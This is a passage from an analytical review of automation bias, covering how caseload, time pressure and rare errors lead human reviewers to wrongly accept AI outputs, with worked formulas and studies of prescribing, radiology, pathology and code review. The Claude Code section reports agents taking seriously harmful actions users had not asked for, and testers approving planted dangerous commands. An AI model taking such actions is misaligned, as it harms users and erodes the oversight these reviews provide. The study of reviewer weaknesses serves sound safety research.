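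Time spent was a poor guide to these difficulties. Participants averaged 54 seconds on tables with wrong figures and 55 on tables with right ones. Before adjusting for other characteristics, Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between a person's total time and accuracy. After adjusting, they found that slower participants wrongly accepted fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

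Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but rejected more correct figures. In the cost-benefit formula, a person who thinks well of AI would assign a lower p, the chance that an output is wrong, and so would expect less benefit from each check.

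The experiment only partly supports this interpretation, because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. They could assign the quality of the first three figures, but it had no meaningful effect on later decisions. If beliefs about accuracy govern checking, three wrong figures in a row should have made people more careful. The early errors may have failed to do so partly because participants who missed them had no reason to think less of the AI. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people may have arrived with strong opinions or judged each table on its own.

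### Bonuses that changed nothing

The bonus in this experiment had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on how often participants wrongly accepted the AI's output. This result doesn't fit well with a pure cost-benefit account, in which a higher reward for correct decisions should lead to more checking, as it did in the mazes.

The two studies offered very different payments for accuracy. In the maze study, each correct answer in the better-paid half earned 50 cents, and a perfect score there could earn about as much as the $4 base payment. Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of participants, on top of £1.95 for the task. If everyone had the same chance of winning, the bonus was worth an average of 7.5 pence per person for the whole session. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been too small or seemed out of reach.

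However, the effort of typing a number was also small, and people did respond to it. A defender of the account could say that people weigh a few seconds of immediate work more heavily than a slight chance of money later. This is plausible, but it adds an assumption about how people value effort and delayed rewards. If researchers can explain every bonus that has no effect by calling it too small, these results cannot count against the account.

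Another explanation, from Beck and colleagues, is that participants were already doing their best and the task was difficult. For someone who does not understand the reporting rules, d in the formula is close to zero, so even a large reward adds little to the expected gain from a check. But participants also missed about a fifth of the simpler errors, which left some room for improvement. And if they were all working as hard as they could, it is hard to see why they made fewer corrections when they had to type a number.

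The two experiments support a limited version of the account: effort influences how much people check, and a substantial payment for each correct answer can increase checking, at least in a maze task. They do not show that reviewers will put in the effort a harder check requires merely because accuracy matters more.

### A time budget for reading and checking

Even a reviewer who wants to check everything may not have time. A simple calculation gives the limit. If she has n cases and a total time T, she has an average of T/n for each. If she sets aside a time c to check each case against other sources, T/n − c remains for reading. At a reading speed r, she can read r × (T/n − c) words in that time. For drafts of length L, this gives:

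readable share ≤ min(1, r × (T/n − c) / L)

The minimum is there because she cannot read more than the whole draft. If c is longer than T/n, the plan is impossible and the share is zero.

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Many earlier writers had treated 300 as normal.

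Suppose the doctor has to review 60 drafts in two hours, or one every two minutes. Reading a 300-word draft takes her 75 seconds, which leaves 45 seconds to check it. A 600-word draft would take 150 seconds to read, 30 more than she has. She could read at most 80% of it if she did no checking, and only half if she still set aside 45 seconds to check.

The table shows how much time remains for each draft after she reads it once in full at 240 words per minute. Where she doesn't have time to read the whole draft, the table gives the share she can read if she does no checking.

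| Drafts in two hours | 200 words each | 300 words each | 600 words each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 190 seconds left | 165 seconds left | 90 seconds left |
| 60 | 70 seconds left | 45 seconds left | 80% readable |
| 120 | 10 seconds left | 80% readable | 40% readable |

Case load and output length both add to the total number of words the doctor has to read. Thirty drafts of 600 words leave her 45 minutes for checking over the whole session, and so do sixty drafts of 300 words. With sixty drafts, though, she has only 45 seconds to check each one, instead of 90. Checking usually involves more reading, and at the same speed she can read 180 words of a patient's record in 45 seconds, provided she finds the right page instantly.

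Brysbaert estimates that most adults read 175 to 300 words per minute, with lower averages for older adults and people reading English as a second language. If the doctor reads 175 words per minute, she has 17 seconds of the two minutes left to check a 300-word draft, and she can read at most 58% of a 600-word one. If she reads 300 words per minute, reading the 600-word draft takes her the full two minutes, leaving no time to check it.

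Looking for errors may slow her down further. Brysbaert describes an older test in which students read college-level paragraphs and marked a word in each that did not fit. They averaged 154 words per minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. These figures include the time spent marking, but the task resembles review more than ordinary reading does. At 154 words per minute, a 300-word draft takes almost the whole two minutes. Students managed about 309 words per minute on an easier test of the same type, so the slowdown depends on the text and on how hard the errors are to notice.

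The formula sets an upper limit on how much a reviewer can read carefully. It does not predict how many errors a reviewer will accept, and measuring that takes experiments on case load and time limits. A doctor can skim a paragraph and may still catch an obvious mistake. She can also divide her time unequally, spending ten seconds on a routine refill to leave more time for a complicated case. When the session is full, checking one draft takes time away from checking another, so it makes sense to spend the time where errors are most likely or most dangerous, if she can tell where that is.

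### Faster reading of scans tagged normal

AI systems are sometimes designed to make that judgment for the reviewer. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied one such system at 12 breast-screening sites in Germany. It tagged scans as normal when they looked very unlikely to show cancer. It also had a "safety net", which alerted radiologists if they had judged a highly suspicious scan unsuspicious.

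Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 30 seconds on scans with no classification, and 99 seconds on safety-net cases. Reading time followed the AI's classification, as the cost-benefit account would predict for people who trust the tags. But the software selected scans that looked normal, and radiologists might have read those quickly without any tag. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the group that worked without AI, so they could not isolate the tag's effect.

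Radiologists can also read faster without reading less accurately. After adjustment for differences between the groups, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, while recalling a similar share of women for further tests. They accepted 1,077 of the safety net's alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also did not treat the normal tag as final. They sent 8,032 scans with that tag to a conference of several radiologists, and 20 of those women proved to have cancer.

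Detection could still have fallen among the scans tagged normal without this showing in the overall rate. The software also tagged scans in the group without AI support, but radiologists there did not see the tags, so the two groups can be roughly compared. Radiologists found cancer in 1.3 of every 10,000 normal-tagged scans in the AI group and 2.3 of every 10,000 in the other group. One would expect this difference if seeing the tags made radiologists less careful, although both groups sent about 5% of normal-tagged scans to a conference. The rates are also based on only 20 and 25 cancers and are not adjusted for differences between the groups, which could arise because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. A stronger test would hide the tag on randomly chosen scans and follow the women long enough to find missed cancers.

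## More cases and competing tasks

Psychologists first measured how competing tasks affect the supervision of automation in flight simulators. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a manual tracking task, managed the fuel, and supervised an automated routine that detected system malfunctions. When the routine missed a malfunction, they had to notice it themselves.

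In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, an automated routine caught either a constant share of malfunctions, low or high, or a share that alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people working with constant automation caught far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied. Both groups had the same three tasks, so workload alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent.

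When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This supported the view that automation causes trouble mainly for people who are busy with something else. The result is not decisive, because when people already catch most failures, there is little room for reliability to affect detection. Malfunctions in a simulator are also easier to verify than most statements in a letter.

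*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not cure complacency. It also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

### Longer lists and interruptions

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the 2017 experiment on medication alerts, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list contained one prescription that was dangerous for that patient. The software correctly flagged the dangerous prescription for three patients and gave no alerts for another three. For the remaining three, it failed to flag the dangerous prescription and raised a false alarm about a safe drug.

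The experimenters told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check the built-in drug reference. They also varied the workload. Some scenarios were short, with three drugs and six relevant facts about the patient and the prescriptions. Others were just as short but included an interruption, in which the student had to find and remember three facts to calculate a dose. The long scenarios had eight drugs and 17 facts.

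| Scenario | Dangerous prescription missed, no alerts | Dangerous prescription missed, wrong alerts | Safe drug withheld, no alerts | Safe drug withheld, wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Short, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Long | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Correct alerts helped students a great deal, and those who had them missed only 8.3% of the dangerous prescriptions. Wrong alerts greatly worsened students' performance in every condition, but students who had them made about as many errors in the long and interrupted scenarios as in the short ones.

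The experiment was poorly suited to detecting an effect of load. The researchers chose the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 percentage points between wrong alerts and no alerts. That was enough for the main effect of the alerts, but the experiment could easily have missed a change of five or ten points due to load. The researchers also used a stricter significance threshold than that calculation assumed, which further lowered the chance of detecting an effect.

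The longer lists barely made the dangerous prescription harder to find, either. Students without alerts missed it 48% of the time in long scenarios and 46% in short ones. The paper suggests that the two levels of complexity may have been too similar. The interruptions were also mild, because students had ample time afterwards and could see their half-finished orders on the screen.

The interruption appeared only while a student was viewing drug information, and the researchers excluded students who did not trigger it. This removed 36 of 120 students in the scenarios without alerts but only four in those with wrong alerts, so the comparison probably left out some of the students who checked least.

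Earlier experiments on task difficulty had conflicting results. The paper describes one by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored a system less well when they read raw numbers and had to remember the critical values than when they watched gauges with marked danger zones. In another, Goddard and colleagues gave family doctors prescribing questions of varying difficulty. Without advice, the doctors answered harder questions less accurately, but difficulty did not change how often they made commission errors. This is better evidence against an effect of difficulty than the students' results, because the doctors' accuracy without advice confirmed that the harder questions were harder.

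No reviewer in these experiments had a long queue of cases. Each student handled nine patients, and no colleague was waiting for the next prescription. The results are therefore better evidence about the effects of case complexity than about those of case load.

### Misses that would happen anyway

Busy people also overlook things when they have no automation to rely on. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024) notes that a radiologist's ability to detect an abnormality varies with tiredness and stress. It reproduces Kim and Mansfield's breakdown of radiology errors, in which the reader had overlooked a finding that was visible in retrospect in 42% of cases. In another 22%, the reader had found one abnormality and then missed another, a pattern called satisfaction of search. A heavy case load gives a radiologist more chances to make such mistakes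 in a day, and it may also raise the share of abnormalities she misses if it tires her or divides her attention.

More misses under a heavy load are therefore not enough to show more automation bias. The relevant quantity is an interaction, meaning the amount by which load changes the effect of the automation:

interaction = (misses with AI − misses without AI, at high load) − (misses with AI − misses without AI, at low load)

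Suppose a doctor working alone misses 10% of errors on a quiet morning and 25% on a busy one. With AI drafts, she misses 20% on a quiet morning and 35% on a busy one. The AI adds ten points on both kinds of morning, so the interaction between AI and workload is zero. A hospital that looked only at the mornings with AI would see misses rise from 20% to 35% and might wrongly conclude that the workload had made her defer more to the drafts. If she instead missed 50% on busy mornings with AI, the AI would add 25 points on busy mornings and ten on quiet ones, so the interaction would be 15 points.

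Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. In the example with no interaction in points, the AI doubles the doctor's misses on a quiet morning but multiplies them by only 1.4 on a busy one, so its effect shrinks when measured as a ratio. Researchers who want to claim an interaction should choose between points and ratios before they see the data.

In the prescribing experiment, wrong alerts raised the share of dangerous prescriptions that students missed by 33.3 percentage points in short scenarios and 26.7 in long ones, an interaction of about −7 points. They raised the share of safe drugs that students withheld by 65.8 and 51.7 points, an interaction of about −14. If anything, the automation had less effect in the long scenarios. The published tests compared pairs of conditions and did not test these interactions, so both could be due to chance, but neither supports the idea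 that load increases automation bias.

The 1993 simulator experiment isolates a different effect because it compared automation of constant reliability with automation of variable reliability. This difference affected performance when people had competing tasks but not when they were only monitoring. Load therefore interacted with the kind of automation, although very good performance in the monitoring-only condition may have exaggerated the interaction.

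### When errors are rare

A reviewer who seldom finds a mistake has good reason to expect the next output to be right. Iannessi and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe how a radiologist combines an image with prior expectations about the patient. The same rule applies to a reviewer who notices something odd in a draft:

odds that the draft is wrong = odds before noticing × (frequency of the oddity in wrong drafts ÷ frequency in right drafts)

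Suppose an unusual dose is nine times as common in wrong drafts as in right ones. If one draft in ten is wrong, the odds that a draft is wrong start at 1 to 9 and become even once the doctor notices an unusual dose. If only one draft in fifty is wrong, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%. A doctor who lets the dose pass in the second case will usually be right, even though it looks just as unusual as in the first.

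When errors are rare, a reviewer can therefore wrongly accept a larger share of them without any loss of skill or effort. In signal detection terms, a lower error rate raises the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes. If the doctor with a sensitivity of 2.12 considers wrongful acceptances and needless rejections equally bad, her best policy catches about half of the wrong drafts when one draft in ten is wrong, but only about 22% when one in fifty is. To keep catching half at the lower error rate, she would have to treat a wrongful acceptance as more than five times as bad as a needless rejection.

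Even so, fewer wrong drafts would reach patients in the second case. Out of 1,000 drafts, she would send about 49 of the 100 wrong ones in the first case and 16 of the 20 wrong ones in the second.

Experiments on older automation fit this prediction. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites Bailey and Scerbo's finding that people are more prone to automation bias when the automation is highly accurate. But errors don't have to be rare to have large effects. In the prescribing experiment, three of the six alerts each student could receive were false, yet students withheld the safe drug after 64% of the false alarms.

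*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that planted a rare error among AI outputs. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a user's computer and, in its manual mode, asks for permission first. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a separate test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They arranged the test so that nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation was about.

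Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) rejected the command, and the other 86.4% wrongly accepted it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The danger was supposed to be obvious from the command itself, without searching through a patient's record or understanding complicated reporting rules, so most of the failures probably came from people who did not read the command closely.

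The decline fits the idea that reviewing many outputs makes people less careful, but it also fits a reasonable change in expectations. After seeing n safe prompts and no dangerous ones, a person with no other information could use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance that the next prompt is dangerous at 1/(n + 2). This is one in 12 after ten prompts and one in 52 after fifty. The experimenters used one dangerous command per session, and they would have had to vary how often such commands appeared to separate expectations from tiredness.

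Another weakness of the comparison between early and late prompts is that Anthropic does not describe randomizing the position of the dangerous command. Testers who reached fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start, in which case their poor performance would not show that they had become worse.

The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. People may be more careful with code they care about. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it used the study to justify replacing manual prompts with its own automated check as the default. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so readers cannot tell whether the testers had trouble telling dangerous commands from safe ones or were reluctant to reject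 any command.

Even with these limits, an 86% wrongful acceptance rate among more than a thousand testers is hard to dismiss, since they needed only to read a command and refuse it.

### Alert fatigue and approval fatigue

A large volume of outputs can also make people accept fewer of them. Hospital software may warn about so many possible drug problems that clinicians develop alert fatigue and begin dismissing the warnings without reading them. They will then dismiss some correct warnings along with the irrelevant ones, which is disuse of the software rather than overreliance on it.

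Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to the commands they approve. Similar inattention to drug warnings has the opposite effect, since people usually dismiss them. In both cases, people probably choose whichever response lets them get on with their work. Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions data also fits this explanation, since people rejected fewer AI figures when each rejection required some typing.

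If this is right, the effect of caseload on wrongful acceptance depends on how the clinic sets up its software. A tired doctor will tend to send a draft when sending is easier than rejecting. If rejecting took one click and sending required a typed reason, a heavy caseload might instead lead to many needless rejections.

People who dismiss a correct warning are not necessarily fatigued. The students in the prescribing experiment overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios, even though they had received only a few alerts. They had considered the alerts and disagreed with them for bad reasons, often citing the condition the drug was meant to treat or the fact that the patient took it regularly.

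Anthropic reported in its earlier post that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in everyday use, and in its August 2026 post that they accepted 97%. Neither figure is a wrongful acceptance rate, because most of the commands were probably safe.

The approval rate does set a lower limit when errors are common:

wrongful acceptance rate ≥ 1 − (share of outputs rejected ÷ share of outputs that are wrong)

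If users reject 3% of commands and 6% are wrong, they must have accepted at least half of the wrong ones. If fewer than 3% are wrong, the formula gives a negative number, and the approval rate gives no information about how many dangerous commands users approved. The rise in approval from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less attentive or that Claude proposed fewer commands that deserved rejection.

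Users behaved differently when Claude showed them a plan for a whole piece of work. They rejected 39% of plans, so they do not approve everything they see. However, a user may reject a sound plan because she wants something else, so this figure does not measure error detection either.

Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Approval rates exclude the commands these users allowed in advance, which run without the user reviewing them.

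Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. This suggests that manual approval lets harmful commands through in real work. However, these are percentages of flagged sessions, not of wrong commands. Users chose their own settings, and an AI model graded the harm.

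### Code review after output doubled

Software companies keep detailed records of who reviews what, so they are a useful place to study a growing case load. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it is merged into the shared code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

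By April 2026, each active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

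| Human review | For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | For the 310 that replaced them by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with comments grew about 1.7 times, only a little faster than the number of reviewers. Reviews without comments nearly tripled, and changes that no other person had reviewed increased ninefold. He and colleagues found the same pattern in individual work. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. It looks as though each reviewer had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and the extra work received either a quick approval or no review by another person.

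Reviewers did not treat AI-written changes more leniently than others. After adjustment for size, changes labelled as AI-written were as likely to receive a human review as others by the same author in the same month. After the mandate, they also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. A shortage of reviewing time explains the decline in human review better than special trust in AI-written code does. The company had also begun to accept some changes with only automated approval, so part of the decline came from policy rather than lapses by reviewers.

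He and colleagues report that the merge rate stayed nearly flat, falling from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. They interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not claim that quality was unaffected.

These figures do not measure wrongful acceptance. The merge rate counts all accepted changes, whether sound or faulty. A reversal shows that someone regretted accepting a change, but it can happen only after someone discovers the problem, which may take months. If fewer people look at the code, they might also discover fewer problems.

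The number of reversals could stay steady even if reviewers began to miss a much larger share of faulty changes. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers accept 20% of those, so twenty faulty changes go through. If AI tools improve until only 50 in every 1,000 are faulty, but hurried reviewers accept 40% of them, twenty still go through. The wrongful acceptance rate has doubled, but the company's records look the same. An approval without comments is also ambiguous, since the reviewer may have read the change carefully and found nothing to say.

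Review practices vary widely across other software projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most AI-assisted pull requests by people were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found more human review in AI-related code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use.

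That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The researchers detected no AI-written pull requests in early 2024, so these contributors' work was already getting less review than other people's before AI tools could have been the reason.

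## Less time for each case

Time pressure could make a reviewer rely on an AI system more or less. If the clinic cuts the doctor's time for each draft from two minutes to thirty seconds, she may trust the draft because she no longer has time to look up a dose. But reading a draft and weighing it against her own view also takes time. If she already knows what she wants to tell the patient, she may find it quicker to ignore the draft and type two lines herself.

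*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that demanding conditions leave people fewer mental resources for deciding whether to rely on automation, so they decide by intuition. A doctor's intuition might favour either the draft or her own first thought, so this argument doesn't establish whether she would rely on the draft more or less under those conditions.

Time pressure may strengthen anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first information one receives. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) describes anchoring as a process in which people start from an anchor and make an effort to adjust away from it, and under time pressure they may stop adjusting sooner. A hurried reviewer should therefore end up closer to whichever answer came first, whether it was the AI's or her own.

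### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of a time limit on 28 people who work with tissue samples in clinics. Of these, 25 were fully qualified pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

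Pathologists normally estimate the share of tumour cells by eye because counting them takes too long. The study used a real AI system that was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest. The researchers scored an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the minimum share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires.

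| Measure | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when working alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those negative consultations (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight on the pathologist's own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

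Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in about 7% of AI-aided judgments, with or without the countdown. This is weak evidence that time pressure has no effect. If the judgments are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points, so the true rate under time pressure could be anywhere from 3% to 11%.

The finding that errors were larger under time pressure is also uncertain. Each average comes from only 19 judgments, which varied widely. The difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of roughly 6.2, so it could easily be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues give only descriptive figures for this comparison because they had too few cases for the tests they had planned.

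The evidence that pathologists gave the AI's estimate more weight is stronger, because it uses nearly all the judgments. Average reliance, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a statistically significant change. Reliance was lower by about the same amount, 0.06, for each step up a four-step scale of professional experience.

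Greater reliance is not necessarily overreliance, however. A person who has to judge quickly makes larger errors alone and so has better reason to use advice. If her errors and the AI's are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate average of the two estimates uses:

best weight on advice = own error variance ÷ (own error variance + AI error variance)

Suppose the AI's errors are as large as the pathologists' errors without a time limit. The best weight for the AI's estimate is then 0.50. If the pathologists' average error rises from 13.6 to 15.3 points, and their error variance (the average squared error) rises with the square of that average, the best weight becomes 0.56. Rosbach and colleagues observed the same increase of 0.06, so the pathologists may have responded sensibly to their own loss of accuracy. They would still have made larger mistakes in the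 cases where the AI was badly wrong.

Everyone worked alone in the first round and with AI in the second, so practice may account for some of the improvement with AI. It is less likely to explain the differences between timed and untimed images, because the researchers randomised which came first. A pathologist's estimate from two weeks earlier is also only a rough guide to what she would think on her own in the second round, and probably a rougher one if she made it in ten seconds. A regression tends to give a noisier predictor less weight and can give the other more, so some of the apparent shift towards the AI could occur even if the pathologists paid it no more attention. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have helped to measure this.

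Rosbach and colleagues also note that time pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of specimens, not from a countdown on each one. A fixed countdown prevents people from working faster on easy samples to leave more time for hard ones, so it may exaggerate the harm time pressure does on difficult cases.

### Conflicting results with simpler advice

Earlier experiments on time pressure mostly used advice that people could take in at a glance. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied how much time people had and how reliable an automated aid was. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable.

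Time pressure can therefore help when people would otherwise reject too much good advice, and Rice and colleagues suggest it as a possible remedy. But it helps only if the aid is better than the person, and it wouldn't help a reviewer catch the aid's remaining mistakes.

Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey for the opposite result, that people rely on automation less when time is short. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of high or low reliability.

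The shorter time limit reduced performance with or without the aid when the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image. When the advice came after they had inspected it, the shorter limit reduced performance only among people working alone. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

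These results look like a contradiction of Rice and colleagues, but they concern performance, and performance can fall even when reliance rises. Suppose a person adopts the aid's answer in a share s of cases and uses her own judgment in the rest. If a is the aid's accuracy and h is hers, then:

combined accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × h

Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time. With plenty of time, a person is right 90% of the time on her own and adopts the aid's answer in 30% of cases, for a combined accuracy of 91.5%. Under time pressure, her own accuracy falls to 80% and she adopts the aid's answer in 60% of cases. Combined accuracy falls to 89% because the extra reliance on the aid does not make up for her own lost accuracy. If she had adopted the aid's answer in 90% of cases, combined accuracy would have risen to 93.5%.

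Small differences between the experiments, such as the reliability of the aid, could therefore reverse the result. In a related experiment, *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, students had an aid that was right 95% of the time. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) used one that was right 85% of the time and found that it made performance worse overall. They did not replicate the benefit of time pressure, and they suggest that a moderately reliable aid gives little help to people who already do the task well. The time limits may also have differed in severity, since Rieger and colleagues say the earlier findings of greater reliance came from extreme time pressure.

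Their experiment also recorded how much of each X-ray image people searched, which is a more direct measure of automation bias than accuracy. The 45 participants used a mouse to move a small window that uncovered part of the image at a time. In half of the trials they had the aid, which showed a green or red circle before the search to indicate whether it had detected a weapon. When people had five seconds instead of ten, they uncovered less of the images that contained no weapon. Halving the time limits how much anyone can uncover, so this would be evidence of automation bias only if the reduction were greater with the aid than without it.

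### Less time to look or less time to reconsider

A time limit can give people less time to study a case, less time to consider the AI's advice, or both. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues that separated these effects. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. Having less time to study the case did not consistently make them rely more on the advice, and having less time to reconsider after seeing it usually made them rely on it less. This supports the idea that people ignore advice when they have no time to process it, at least when they already have an answer of their own.

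In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited only the time people had to inspect each case. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photographs were of the same person. After answering, participants saw the decision of a simulated facial-recognition system and could change their answer. They had unlimited time to do this but could not look at the faces again. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

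People changed their answers on 17.7% of pairs seen for two seconds and 14.8% of those seen for ten, almost always to the system's answer. But their first answers were worse after two seconds, so they disagreed with the system more often. The reported averages imply that first answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds and 68% after ten, and that people switched in a little under half of their disagreements in both conditions. Time pressure therefore led them to adopt more of the system's answers without making them much more willing to defer when they disagreed.

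Hua and colleagues predicted that people would accept more of the system's mistakes under time pressure. With less time to look, people were less accurate on the pairs the system got wrong, but the system's advice did not do significantly more harm. Wrong advice reduced accuracy by 44% of its starting level in the two-second condition and by 31% in the ten-second condition. Each person saw only two wrong system decisions in each condition, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

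Across all three time limits, participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 138 of the 774 judgments where the system was wrong, or about 18%. The rate was 33% when their first answer had been a guess and 7% when they had felt certain. Reviewers who feel certain seem better able to resist wrong advice, although participants may have felt certain mainly about the easier faces.

The experiment did not test advice that takes a long time to read. The system's advice was one word, "same" or "different", while a drafted letter may be 300 words long. The doctor usually has no first answer to fall back on, and writing her own reply is rarely faster than sending the draft unless the reply is very short. Time pressure is therefore more likely to make her accept a draft she has only skimmed than discard it.

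### Advice after an independent answer

If it matters whether reviewers see the AI's answer before or after forming their own, a clinic could ask for theirs first. Swaroop and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines. Two medicines were acceptable, but one was better because it treated more symptoms. Participants could always check the AI's recommendation, which came with a short explanation, because everything needed to solve the puzzle was on the screen.

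The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the less good one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers defined overreliance as the share of less good or wrong recommendations that matched the participant's answer. This is broader than wrongful acceptance, because it includes medicines that would have worked.

In the main experiment, 316 online workers each had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. The researchers randomly assigned some to see a clock for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each alien. People who saw the advice after giving an initial answer got another 20 seconds to reconsider. The timers turned red when time was up but did not force anyone to answer.

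| Help from AI | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Seconds per alien, no timers | Seconds per alien, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Timers raised overreliance from 41% to 59% among people who saw the AI's advice before answering. Among people who answered before seeing the advice, the rise from 36% to 44% was only marginal. With timers on the screen, overreliance was significantly lower in the group that answered first. These results fit the anchoring account, since time pressure had more effect when people started from the AI's answer.

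Answering first may also help because people do some of the verification before they know what the AI recommends. If their answer differs from the AI's, they know that one of the two needs another look. Someone who sees the recommendation first may never notice that she would have chosen differently.

Under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer per alien, about a third more time than seeing the advice first. At these average speeds, a person who saw the advice first could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and would follow about seven of the AI's 12 flawed recommendations. A person who answered first could treat about 22 and would follow about four of nine flawed ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, so seeing the advice first also produced more correct prescriptions in the same time. Answering first would be worth the extra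 time only if following a flawed recommendation did much more harm than leaving a patient untreated until the next session.

Answering first can also make people miss good advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite a concern from earlier research that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after working out their own answer. The doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment gained nothing from answering first.

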